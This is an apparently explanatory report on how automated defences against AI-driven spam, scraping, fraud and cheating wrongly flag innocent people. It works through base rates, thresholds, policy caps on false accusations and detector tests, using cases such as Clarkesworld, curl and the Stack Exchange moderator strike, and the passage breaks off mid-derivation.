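# Collateral harm to innocent users from defences against AI-driven abuse

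## How defences against AI-driven abuse come to hit innocent people

Websites, schools, publishers and AI companies run automatic defences against spam, fraud, cheating and scraping, which is the bulk copying of web pages. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or sequences of actions on request, has made these abuses cheaper to carry out on a large scale. These operators have responded by adding more checks. Some of the people these checks stop have done nothing wrong, and the harm to them is collateral because the operators meant to stop someone else.

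Noah Dunnagan, a software engineer at the company Railway, lost his Google account on November 28, 2026. An automated system had mistaken him for a bot, according to El Khyat (2026) in *Google mistook a developer for a bot and locked him out*. Such a suspension can cut a person off from their emails, photos and documents all at once. Google soon restored the account and admitted the mistake. It is also expanding its use of verification codes sent by text message, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). This may help other wrongly suspected users if they have a phone number.

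### What each defence looks at

A blocklist is a list of identifiers, most often internet (IP) addresses, that somebody has linked to earlier abuse. The defence checks each visitor against the list and turns away any match. A disposable-email ban rejects sign-ups from email domains (the part of the address after the @ sign) that belong to services offering temporary inboxes, because people who open accounts by the thousand favour such inboxes.

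An AI-text detector estimates from the words alone whether a machine wrote them. Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text's words, because models tend to predict each other's text well. They also weigh style. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, listed some of the clues for NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026): the word "delve", frequent em dashes, ideas in groups of three, and questions the writer immediately answers.

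A bot filter examines how a visitor's software connects and behaves. Cloudflare, an internet company whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, describes the data available to such filters in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). Every request must include an IP address, the browser usually sends its name and version, and the server can record when the request arrived. An identity check instead asks for something that an abuser would struggle to obtain in quantity, such as a phone number, a government document or a hardware key.

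Operators using these defences cannot see the abuse itself, so they apply a rule to everyone who has a trait that abusers share. A spammer who is signing up has not sent any spam yet, and Cloudflare points out that a website cannot tell whether an article fetched by a program will serve one reader or feed a much larger system. Innocent people can have the same traits as abusers. A traveller may use the same relay service as a scraper, and a cautious shopper may keep a throwaway inbox for the same reason as a fraudster, to avoid giving out their real address.

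The gap between the trait a defence measures and the conduct it is meant to catch is clearest in text detection. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane ran excerpts from her own 2019 book through a detector, which reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one passage. Callison-Burch suggested to NPR that this may have happened because language models find the text they trained on unusually predictable, and a published book may well be in the training data. The detector may have measured predictability accurately, but predictability was poor evidence of who wrote the passage.

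### The two errors

A false positive is an innocent user, or a human-written text, that the defence treats as abusive or machine-made. "Innocent" here means only that the person is not doing what the defence is meant to stop. A false negative is an abusive user or a machine-made text that the defence lets through.

Mistaking human writing for AI output and failing to catch AI output can both do harm. A University of Houston-Downtown student received an F over alleged AI-generated work and had to appeal to get the decision overturned (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*). Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter for more than 20 years, sent a sample to a prospective client and was told that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw told NPR that she had written every word and that she believes the result made her lose the larger job; the client says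 the decision was based on experience and fit. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, warns that authors and the industry can lose readers' trust when machine-made work slips through a reputable publisher.

Four quantities describe how a defence performs, and two of them are easy to confuse:

- The **false-positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that the defence flags.
- The **false-negative rate** is the share of abusive cases that it misses.
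- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are abusive before any check takes place.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly abusive.

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom a filter flags, while precision is the share of flagged people who are guilty. The two are easily confused, but a filter that flags only 1% of innocent people can still be wrong about far more than 1% of the people it flags.

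Suppose a website's filter catches 95% of abusers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent users. If 1% of the site's 100,000 sign-ups are abusive, the filter flags 950 of the 1,000 abusers and 990 of the 99,000 innocent users, so more than half the people it stops are innocent. If abuse rises to 20% of sign-ups and the filter stays the same, it flags 19,000 abusers and 800 innocent users, so only about 4% of the people it stops are innocent.

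| Share of sign-ups that are abusive | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Abusers missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 50 | 49% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 250 | 83% |
| 20% | 19,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 96% |

A flag that was right about half the time is now strong evidence of abuse, because the same filter has more abusers to find. Wrong flags fall from 990 to 800 only because the total stays at 100,000, so abusers replace some of the innocent people. If the same 99,000 innocent people signed up and the extra abusers were added to the total, the filter would still stop 990 innocent people.

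The same result follows from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a trait is among abusers than among innocent users. Here the trait is being flagged by the filter, and the ratio is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. The odds of abuse after a flag are the odds before the check multiplied by 95. At a 1% base rate, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 95:99, slightly worse than even. At a 20% base rate, it raises them from 1:4 to nearly 24:1.

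An innocent person's risk is 1% in every row of the table. The last column gives an operator good reason to trust the filter more as abuse grows, and the operator can reasonably act faster on each flag. This doesn't help innocent people who sign up, and it may hurt them, because an operator who is confident in the flags has less reason to listen when someone protests.

One per cent is also an average, so some innocent users can face a much higher risk than others. Suppose that 95% of innocent users face a risk of 0.5%, and the remaining 5%, who happen to share some trait with abusers, face a risk of 10.5%. The overall rate is still 1%. But among 99,000 innocent sign-ups, the smaller group, with fewer than 5,000 people, receives about 520 of the 990 wrong flags.

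The unevenness gets worse when many websites use such filters, because people carry the same traits from site to site. Where the filters rely on the same address data or browser signals, their errors fall repeatedly on the same people, and someone wrongly blocked by one site is more likely to be blocked by others. If 50 websites each ran such a filter and their errors were independent, about 40% of innocent people would be wrongly blocked at least once, but hardly anyone would be blocked many times.

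### Moving the threshold

Many defences produce a score and act when it exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. Cloudflare gives a simple example based on request rates. A server might allow each client ten requests a second. A virtual private network (VPN) relays many customers' traffic through its own addresses, so it will exceed that limit even when all its customers are behaving normally. The operator might therefore allow a shared address 100 requests a second. This would let the ordinary customers through, but also a scraper on the same VPN that kept its rate to 90.

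The sign-up filter behaves the same way. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 99% of abusers and flags 5% of innocent users, while a looser one catches 80% and flags 0.2%. (These figures are invented, but the trade-off is general.) At 1% abuse, moving to the strict setting catches 40 more abusers and stops 3,960 more innocent people. Moving to the loose setting lets in 150 more abusers and spares 792 innocent people. The best setting depends on how much harm each error does. Changing the threshold can't reduce both errors at once; the operator would need a signal on which abusers and innocent users overlap less.

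The harm from a false positive also depends on what happens after the flag. The operator can challenge a suspicious visitor with a test or delay instead of blocking them outright, and an editor can decline a story without saying why. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, does not screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he told NPR. Under this rule, a wrongly flagged writer still loses a sale but keeps their reputation.

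### What generative AI changes

Submissions rose early at Clarke's magazine, *Clarkesworld*, from roughly 1,100 a month in 2021 to twice that by February 2023, and Clarke closed the submission portal for a time. He estimates that his own workload grew by about 30%. Writing even a bad story used to take some effort, which kept the number of bad stories down. A language model removes most of that effort, but reading each story takes an editor as much work as before.

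Bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, according to Cloudflare figures reported in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had predicted in March that the bot share would not exceed half until the end of 2027. The security company Thales classes 40% of internet traffic as "bad bots" in its *Bad Bot Report* (2026).

Neither number can serve as a base rate. Both companies sell protection against bots, and there is no standard measure because no provider sees the whole web. Much of the automated traffic is also old and harmless. In IBM's *The web’s top user?*, Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead at the company, attributes a lot of Cloudflare's figure to long-standing scrapers and search-engine indexing, and her colleague Sandi Besen notes that one question to a research agent can set off some 20 searches. Most importantly,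 the numbers are shares of requests, while defences usually have to classify visitors. If one bot sends 99 requests and 99 people send one each, half the traffic is automated but 99% of the visitors are human. So even if most requests on the web come from machines, a sign-up page may still be near the top row of the table.

Abuse has changed in appearance as well as volume. According to Thales, 41% of bot attacks pose as the Chrome browser to pass as legitimate traffic, a trick that takes little effort and predates generative AI. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as clicking links and filling in forms, can go further by imitating human browsing, and Osmonbekov notes that those that do so routinely get past traditional filters. Machine-written text is similarly hard to identify, because language models learn from human prose and any feature that marks their output is likely to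 appear in some people's writing too.

This makes the sign-up example less reassuring, because that example held the filter's two rates fixed while abuse grew. If abusers come to look more like everyone else, the operator must accept a higher false-positive rate to keep catching 95% of them. Suppose it rises from 1% to 5%. At 20% abuse, the filter then makes 19,000 correct flags and 4,000 wrong ones. Precision drops from 96% to 83%, which an operator might well tolerate, but each innocent person is five times as likely to be flagged. Growth in abuse raises precision, but it does not offset this added risk to innocent people.

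Some innocent people change how they write to avoid being flagged. McGraw told NPR that she now avoids certain words and constructions and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human. She misses using em dashes. False-positive rates don't measure this harm, because the altered text may not be flagged.

Innocent people now use the same tools as abusers. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare publication by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that about 2.5 billion people regularly used generative AI by mid-2026. Many of them now reach websites through software that fetches pages on their behalf. Cloudflare gives the examples of a chief executive whose browser summarises the news and an enthusiast who automates the purchase of concert tickets. It sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books the tickets and a person who does it by hand.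 "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans," the company writes. A filter that looks for automation will correctly detect it in all of these cases, even though the users are doing nothing abusive.

Whether a block counts as a false positive can depend on the operator's purpose. United Airlines has blocked AI assistants from booking flights (Jairaj, *United blocks AI assistants from booking flights*, November 2026). A customer might ask an assistant to buy a seat, intending to pay for it and fly. If the airline means to stop fraud, its block has hit an innocent user, but if it means to stop every automated booking, the block has worked as designed and the customer's objection is to the rule itself.

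## The case for strict filters

Abuse that gets past a filter also harms innocent people. When scrapers overload an archive's server, readers lose access to it, and when a fake applicant takes a place on a full course, a real student misses out. Supporters of strict filters want operators to count these losses alongside wrongful blocks. They argue that an operator who might otherwise have to close should accept more false positives, because closing would shut out everyone.

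### Readers of overloaded sites

Libraries, archives and museums put collections online for anyone to use, which also makes them easy to scrape. In April 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, a project of the University of Exeter and New York University that advises such institutions, surveyed them about bots. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports that 39 of the 43 respondents had seen a recent rise in traffic, and that 27 of those 39 attributed at least part of it to bots. Many first learned of the problem from server alerts or from users' emails saying that the collection was offline. One team could not reach its own administrative login page.

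The survey can't show how common such outages are. Weinberg warns that institutions in trouble were more likely to answer, and calls the attribution of traffic to bots "more art than science". Some respondents had bots but no trouble. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025), a survey of research repositories, provides similar evidence. Bots had affected over 90% of the 66 repositories that responded, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, though those with problems may have been more likely to reply to this survey too.

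Bots also cost more to serve than people do. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, so a site can keep copies ready and deliver them cheaply. Bots request even the pages that hardly anyone reads, and those have to come from the main servers. Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, concluded that bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic.

Narrow blocks often fail against this traffic. Bridget Almas, who raised one of the first public alarms in November 2024, described one harvester that sent requests from more than 200 addresses at once and others that changed their software's name with every request. Operators have therefore blocked whole ranges of addresses or entire countries, and open-source software projects facing a similar surge have blocked countries too. Other sites use Anubis, a tool that tests each visitor's browser. Until version 1.20, it shut out anyone who had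 turned off JavaScript, according to OSNews' *Anubis, tool to stop “AI” crawler abuse, gains non-JavaScript option*.

Suppose an archive has 10,000 readers a day, and scrapers take it down for two days a month. Its readers lose 20,000 visits. If the archive can prevent the outages by blocking a country that supplies 3% of its readers, readers lose 9,000 visits over a 30-day month. By that count the block is clearly better, but it shuts that country's readers out for the whole month instead of two days.

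The count also leaves out readers who reach papers through other services. COAR (2025), the confederation of repositories behind Shearer and Walk's survey, noted that institutions blocking machine access had inadvertently shut out scholarly aggregators, indexes and directories. Researchers use these services to find papers, so blocking them can make a paper harder to find even for people who can still open it.

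### Volunteers and editors

Volunteers have limited time, and an institution can't expand it the way it can rent a bigger server. The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used networking tool, has only a few active maintainers. It used to pay bounties for finding security flaws. The money attracted AI-generated reports, and etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* describes the vast majority as nonsense that took a long time to rule out.

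Before curl stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried milder measures. LWN reports that he added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Goodin (2026) reports in *Overrun with AI slop, cURL scraps bug bounties* that Stenberg also had the maintainers' "intact mental health" in mind.

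A ban on AI would also have blocked useful work. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026), Stenberg knows of over a hundred sound AI-assisted reports that led to fixes in curl. Ending the bounty let curl keep receiving such reports while giving people less reason to invent flaws. The change adds no false positives because it doesn't involve accusing anyone, but it denies every honest researcher the chance of a reward. The project also threatens to ban and publicly ridicule people who send bad reports. That might well keep away honest beginners who use their real names, though people acting in bad faith under throwaway names have little to fear from it.

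Neil Clarke had a similar problem with AI-written submissions at *Clarkesworld*. The magazine paid 12 cents a word and was always open to submissions, and Clarke saw that such markets were hit harder than those with lower pay or short submission windows (Willison, 2023). Newser reports that the magazine banned more than 500 submitters in the first 20 days of February 2023. Spam that led to bans made up 38% of that month's submissions. According to Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023), Clarke considered detectors unreliable and thought a submission fee would exclude too many legitimate authors. The magazine's temporary closure to submissions turned everyone away, but it at least treated new and established authors alike.

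The magazine is open again, and Clarke now rejects stories on suspicion that a model "assisted" or translated them, even without being sure enough to ban the author. Clarke also marks these authors for closer scrutiny. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports 14,805 submissions in 2025, or 1,233 a month. That total includes the suspicious stories but excludes the AI-generated ones that led to bans. Suspicious stories and total submissions both grew by about 130 a month over the year, which suggests that suspicious stories account for nearly all of the growth.

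This is a strict filter with a mild penalty. Clarke doesn't want to spend long investigating each doubtful story, and believes that none of them would have been accepted anyway. If that's right, a wrongly suspected author loses little on the first story. The mark stays, though, and could matter when the same person sends a better story. Suspicion of machine translation probably falls most often on people who write in other languages.

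Without a strict filter, magazines may stop reading strangers' work. Clarke warned in 2023 that publishers might retreat to authors they already knew. Wildhouse Publishing (2026), a small press, describes a wave of closures since then and says editors have shifted towards trusted contacts. A first-time author is better off with an editor who wrongly rejects some human stories than with one who accepts none from unknown writers. This is a good argument for strictness only if the editor would otherwise have closed to unknown writers.

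### Students competing with fake ones

At the San Jose–Evergreen Community College District in California, a 50-person online class once filled within minutes, with another 100 names on the waiting list. The college later found that only six of the students were real, according to Good Morning America. The rest were "ghost students", which criminals create from stolen or invented identities to collect financial aid. Fortune (2025) reports that some criminals use AI to enrol ghost students in bulk, and that homework has been submitted in the ghost students' names to keep their places until the money arrives. The US Department of Education found that $90 million had gone to ineligible students, including $30 million paid out under the stolen identities of dead people.

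Community colleges are designed to admit almost anyone, so they can't just become more selective. Kiran Kodithala, whose company N2N Services runs the fraud-detection platform LightLeap, told Fortune (2025) that across 1.2 million applications to 75 Californian colleges, about 26% of students were fraudulent. Fortune also reported that LightLeap flagged 7.6% of applications in Santa Barbara and 65.3% in the small Lassen district.

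These are shares of applications flagged, and some of the flagged applicants may be real. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of genuine applicants and misses no fraud. About 25 of the 4,652 flags in Lassen would then be wrong. In Santa Barbara, which processed 320,487 applications, about 3,000 of the 24,485 flags would be wrong, or roughly one in eight. A college in Lassen could reasonably treat a flag as near-proof of fraud, but one in Santa Barbara should check before refusing anyone.

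Stricter checks seem to have worked. In one case that Fortune covered, ghost enrolments had fallen from 14,000 to fewer than 3,000 by spring 2025, and the Department of Education required new identity checks that autumn. There seems to be no public count of real students whom such checks have wrongly stopped, but there are two likely ways for it to happen. Kodithala says that traditional identity checks work less well for people aged 18 to 24, perhaps because they have had less time to build up financial records. Colón reports in *Ghost Students* that the State Center district, around Fresno, has reduced its losses partly by paying out aid more slowly, which presumably makes real students wait too.

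Doing nothing would also hurt these students. A fact sheet from the House Education and Workforce Committee says that fraud can delay aid and crowd people out of classes. The bill it promotes would screen applications for federal aid and require identity verification from high-risk applicants. Flagged students could still receive aid once they verified their identity, so most of those wrongly flagged should get through, though it would take them some time. The requirement would be hardest on students who lack the right documents.

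### The Stack Exchange dispute

Volunteer moderators do much of the policing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, they banned AI-generated answers because too many were wrong. Stack Exchange, the company that runs the site, supported them by allowing 30-day suspensions for a first offence. The ban still stands, and Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) calls such content "substantially harmful" to people looking for correct answers.

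On May 29, 2023, Stack Exchange privately told moderators to stop suspending people for suspected AI use and to accept only an author's freely given admission as evidence. The company had run detectors on posts written before ChatGPT's release, and they had misjudged 32% of them as machine-written, with a margin of error of 6 points. Requiring several detectors to agree lowered the rate only to about 12%. When it later published the policy, Stack Exchange (2023) also reported that Pakistan received 3.6 times as many AI suspensions as its share of participation would predict, Bangladesh 2.7 times, India 1.75 times and the United States 0.6 times.

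Moderators went on strike on June 5. In an open letter, they argued that the new rule permitted nearly all AI-generated answers and would let false information and plagiarism spread. They also objected that the private instructions differed from the public ones. The company told IT Brew (2023) that only 22% of moderators were involved, while Mithical, one of the strikers, said these 127 people made up most or all of the most active teams.

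The company then published more of its evidence. Philippe Beaudette, its vice president of community, had tested a single detector on another sample of 500 older answers. *GPT on the platform* reports that the detector wrongly flagged about one in 5.5 at its middle setting and one in 13 at a much stricter one. The company wanted fewer than one in 50. The detector met that limit only at an extreme threshold, where the sample was too small to trust and the detector might catch very little AI text.

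Beaudette worried most about the people who posted three or more answers in a week. Before the company allowed suspensions for a first AI offence, about 0.4% of them were suspended within three weeks; afterwards, 6.6% were. These users had written about half the site's answers, and their number had fallen by 42% since ChatGPT's release.

Accurate enforcement could also have raised suspensions, since many people had started pasting in AI answers. The company therefore tried to estimate the number of AI answers from the drafts its software saves whenever a writer pauses for several seconds. Someone who pastes a finished answer usually leaves few drafts. The company compared how many answers had many drafts and how many had few, and estimated that there were about 700 AI answers a week in early 2023 but only 70 to 100 by June. If each suspended user had posted just three AI answers, there would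 have been at least 330 a week. The company took the gap as a sign of many false positives.

This evidence is suggestive but has weaknesses. Someone who pastes in an AI answer and then edits it may leave as many drafts as an ordinary writer. The company admitted that measurement error or a change in behaviour could explain the gap, and that false positives might still be rare. Nor does the 6.6% figure mean that the site was losing 6.6% of its regulars every week, because a person who answered often for three weeks and was then suspended would count in all three weekly figures. The user kaya3 questioned why the company had chosen these cut-offs, and argued that even 70 to 100 AI answers a week would pile up and mislead readers, who vote for them because they look good.

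Moderators also disputed the claim that they relied on online detectors. The 32% error rate is strong evidence against using a detector alone, but it doesn't measure the mistakes of a person who also looks at the question, the author's earlier posts and the speed of the answers. The country figures are also limited because the company compared suspensions with participation rather than with AI use. One commenter pointed out that some countries may have more ChatGPT enthusiasts. Moderators couldn't check this because only the company could link users to countries in bulk.

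The moderators found about a hundred posts whose authors had confirmed using AI when challenged. These posts show that many accusations were correct, but not how many others were wrong. In November 2023, some of the moderators and users ran a test in which 33 volunteers judged answers with the surrounding context visible. The 11 current moderators among them confidently labelled roughly 2% of the human-written answers and about a third of the AI-generated ones as AI-generated.

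That error rate is close to the company's limit of one in 50. But it comes from a small group of volunteers, and even a 2% error rate would wrongly remove many answers when most are written by people. In early 2023 the company estimated that 2.5% of answers were AI-generated, which implies a total of about 28,000 answers a week. If moderators had judged all of them at the rates in the test, they would have removed about 230 AI answers and 600 human ones a week. But they were often looking at answers that other users had already flagged, where AI was presumably much more common, so their real record was probably better, though nobody measured it.

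In August 2023 Stack Exchange withdrew its policy, and Beaudette apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. The company's interim rule let moderators act on one strong sign of AI use or several weak ones, but they had to be able to name those signs if staff asked. The list of signs stayed secret at the moderators' request because abusers could use it to avoid detection, which means wrongly suspended users can't see it either.

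The company had good evidence that detectors were unsafe to use alone, and the moderators had good evidence that they could recognise some AI answers without detectors. Neither side could say what share of suspended users were innocent. The compromise therefore seems sensible, because it lets moderators protect readers and gives staff something specific to check.

### When a block only moves the cost

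Strict filters are easiest to justify when the service would otherwise fail for everyone and the operator can't afford a narrower defence. A small archive that scrapers have knocked offline may meet both conditions. A large museum with spare capacity doesn't, and would struggle to justify blocking a whole country just to save on hosting. Even the small archive may not need a permanent block. Weinberg found that bots tend to arrive in short swarms, so a temporary block might prevent the outage and let readers back in afterwards.

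Human reviewers are harder to protect in this way, because a doubtful report or story still takes time to judge. But an operator can often reduce the penalty. *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* describes a small forum that now uses an AI agent to check new members' posts for signs of machine writing. The agent flags suspicious posts and explains why. The operator reports that this has been very accurate and takes far less time than before. The burden still falls entirely on new members, but a moderator can release posts flagged by mistake.

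Operators also hear much more about abuse than about false positives. Archive staff learn of an outage when angry emails arrive, and curl's maintainers read every bad report themselves. A reader in a blocked country may assume the site is broken, and a new author whose story is rejected has no way of knowing that the editor suspected AI. An operator who judges a strict filter by complaints is therefore likely to underestimate its harm. The easiest remedy is to let through a small random sample of suspicious cases and see how many are innocent. That works for stories and sign-ups, where one mistake does little damage, but an archive already close to collapse may not be able to risk it.

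## The case for a fixed limit on false accusations

If an operator accepts more false positives whenever abuse grows, innocent people face a higher risk of a wrongful flag because of what strangers do. Supporters of a fixed limit think this is unfair. They argue that the risk should stay under a ceiling, say 1%, whether abusers make up a hundredth of all cases or half of them. If a filter can't catch enough abuse under that ceiling, the operator has to find another defence.

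*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) gives the example of an academic conference with 20,000 submissions, 1% of which break its AI rules. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 198 authors. If the organisers loosened the threshold to a 5% rate, the detector would wrongly flag 990.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want organisers to state their limit before seeing any cases, which they call "the only point at which that number can be chosen honestly". An organiser who already has suspicious papers will be tempted to pick a threshold that catches them.

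### From criminal law to a refused sign-up

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Supporters of a fixed limit share that priority, but Blackstone's ratio, read literally, is a trade-off rather than a limit. It treats one wrongful punishment as being as bad as ten wrongful escapes, so a court that followed it would convict whenever it was more than ten-elevenths (about 91%) sure of guilt.

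That rule gives innocent people less protection as abuse grows. In the earlier sign-up example, a flag was right 49% of the time when 1% of sign-ups were abusive, and 96% of the time when 20% were. An operator who required flags to be right at least 91% of the time would ignore them all in the first case and act on them all in the second, including the 800 that were wrong. A cap keeps an innocent person's risk of being wrongly accused the same in both cases.

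The comparison with criminal law fits cheating charges best. A university decides what a student did, records the finding and can fail or expel them. A website that refuses a sign-up makes no public finding, and the person can often go elsewhere. A 1% limit on false accusations may be far too loose for cheating charges and stricter than necessary for sign-ups. But some refusals do serious harm, such as when someone loses an email account or many sites turn the same person away.

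Blackstone was also writing about the end of a process in which the accused could answer the evidence, whereas a flag usually comes at the start of one. A flag that only prompts an instructor to read an essay more closely is more like a police officer's question than a verdict, but it becomes a verdict if the software immediately suspends the account. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia therefore make the limit depend on what the flag leads to. They would accept a weakly tested screen for deciding what to read first, but want a stated error rate before a flag can lead to a misconduct case. Even then, they would require other evidence before any sanction, because an author can't rebut a score alone.

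### How a policy cap works

The economists Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, describe a procedure for limiting false accusations that they call a policy cap. The institution first chooses the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate. It then runs a detector on text it knows people wrote, and sets the threshold so that the share flagged stays within the cap. For a 1% cap, the threshold goes at the 99th percentile of the human scores, which is where *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) sets it for research abstracts. Finally, the institution runs the detector on known AI text and counts how much it misses.

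The procedure makes detectors comparable, because a 1% false-positive rate means the same thing for every detector, while a score of 0.7 may mean something quite different from one company's detector to another's. The institution can also reject every detector. It should check that the share of AI text missed at the chosen threshold is acceptable too, as Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* explains.

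Jabarian and Imas tried this on 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumé passages and 100 restaurant reviews. They had four language models write a matching passage for each. They then tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and an open-source one based on a model called RoBERTa. With the cap at 0.5%, the detectors missed these shares of the AI text:

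| Detector | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% | 0.35% | 0.10% | 0.35% |
| OriginalityAI | 7.18% | 23.04% | 9.63% | 0.83% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 99.85% | 99.65% | 99.80% | 99.75% |

GPTZero narrowly missed the 0.5% cap on false positives, wrongly flagging about 14 passages when the cap allowed about ten. Its false-positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold that Jabarian and Imas tried between 0.1 and 0.9, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing and missing all the AI text. With a 1% cap, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of the AI text, depending on which model wrote it.

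The open-source detector failed. Its developers had trained it on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and at a threshold of 0.9 it still flagged 90% of the human passages. Meeting the cap required a threshold so high that the detector caught almost no AI text, and even with a 10% cap it missed more than 92%. A school that used this detector at an ordinary threshold would accuse nearly everyone, so a cap would protect most innocent students even though it would make the detector useless.

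Pangram's result is impressive, but it may not hold in schools. Half the passages came from novels published before 2000, and none were student essays. The AI models were leading ones in 2025 and have since been superseded. Jabarian and Imas did not expect their results to last, and recommended regular public audits.

They also suggest that a strict cap in schools would spare students who use AI only to correct their grammar. Later evidence suggests otherwise. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that, at thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram flagged about 80% of research abstracts that a language model had lightly edited. On Jabarian and Imas's passages, Pangram flagged only 0.1% of human text at a threshold of 0.1, so a 0.5% cap would not require thresholds as strict as those. The cap would therefore do little for innocent students whose universities allow such editing.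 *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) similarly reports that Pangram's false-positive rate is high under some definitions of AI text.

An institution therefore has to decide what it permits before it can measure a false-positive rate. If it allows grammar correction, the texts it uses to set the threshold should include some corrected by a model.

### How much data a cap needs

In a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, a detector wrongly flagged none of 495 human-written texts, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.6%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors on *n* independent texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, and 3 divided by 495 is about 0.6%. The test was therefore slightly too small to establish a 0.5% cap with 95% confidence. That takes about 600 texts without an error, and a 0.1% cap takes about 3,000.

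These figures assume that each text is separate evidence. If 99 people wrote five texts each, and a detector tends to treat all of one person's writing alike, the number of separate cases is closer to 99 than 495. In the extreme case, where a person's five texts always pass or fail together, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

Even Jabarian and Imas's corpus is small for checking whether a detector meets a cap. Their strictest cap, 0.01%, allows a fifth of one error in 1,992 passages, so a single error breaks it. GPTZero narrowly missed the 0.5% cap with about 14 errors, but that count would be unsurprising at any true rate from roughly 0.4% to 1.2%, so it does not show that GPTZero's true rate is above the cap.

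A threshold also tends to produce fewer false accusations on the texts used to set it than on new ones. *NormDetect* (2026) describes a test in which a detector called Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21 of 7,521 human documents, 2.8 times the intended rate. That is still under 0.3%, but it would break an institution's promise of at most one false accusation in a thousand.

Changing the length of the texts can push the false-positive rate much further from its target. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tests thresholds meant to give a 5% false-positive rate. When the threshold was set using passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), a detector called Binoculars flagged 29% of ten-token human passages, while a simpler detector flagged only 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average back to 5%, but this requires enough human text of every length.

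A cap on each detector's false-positive rate doesn't cap the rate for several detectors used together. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* considers running 23 detectors and flagging an abstract if any one of them flags it. If each had a 1% false-positive rate and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be about 21%. Real detectors probably share many of their errors, which would lower the figure, but an instructor who tries detectors until one gives a positive result can still exceed a 1% cap that each detector meets.

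Text known to be written by humans is also getting scarcer. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the detector Pangram flagged about 15% of unmodified abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some of these were presumably written with AI help, so nobody can tell how many of the flags were wrong. Older writing avoids that problem, but testing on it may understate the risk of false flags if people have since picked up habits from chatbots. A university could avoid both problems by collecting essays that students write under supervision.

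### A cap for every group

A cap on the overall rate of false accusations can still leave some people at high risk, as in the earlier example where the average rate was 1% but the rate for a small group was 10.5%. Some supporters of a fixed limit therefore want it to apply to each group separately. This matters most where a defence is likely to be biased, as text detectors may be against non-native writers.

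This demand conflicts with another idea of fairness, that a flag should be equally reliable whoever receives it. The conflict follows from an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about scores that American courts used to predict reoffending:

FPR = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × detection rate

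Suppose a filter screens two groups of 1,000 people, one with 100 abusers and the other with 400. In both groups it catches 80% of abusers (its detection rate), and 90% of its flags are correct. In the first group it catches 80 abusers and wrongly flags about nine of the 900 innocent people, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. In the second it catches 320 abusers and wrongly flags about 36 of the 600 innocent people, an FPR of 6%. An innocent person is therefore about six times as likely to be flagged in the second group, even though the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct are the same in both.

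Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They wanted a score of 30% to mean a 30% chance of abuse in every group. They also wanted innocent people to have the same average score in every group, and abusers to have the same average score in every group. Call these averages *x* for innocent people and *y* for abusers, and let *p* be a group's base rate. If the scores mean what they should, the average over the whole group must equal *p*:

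(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, so *x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

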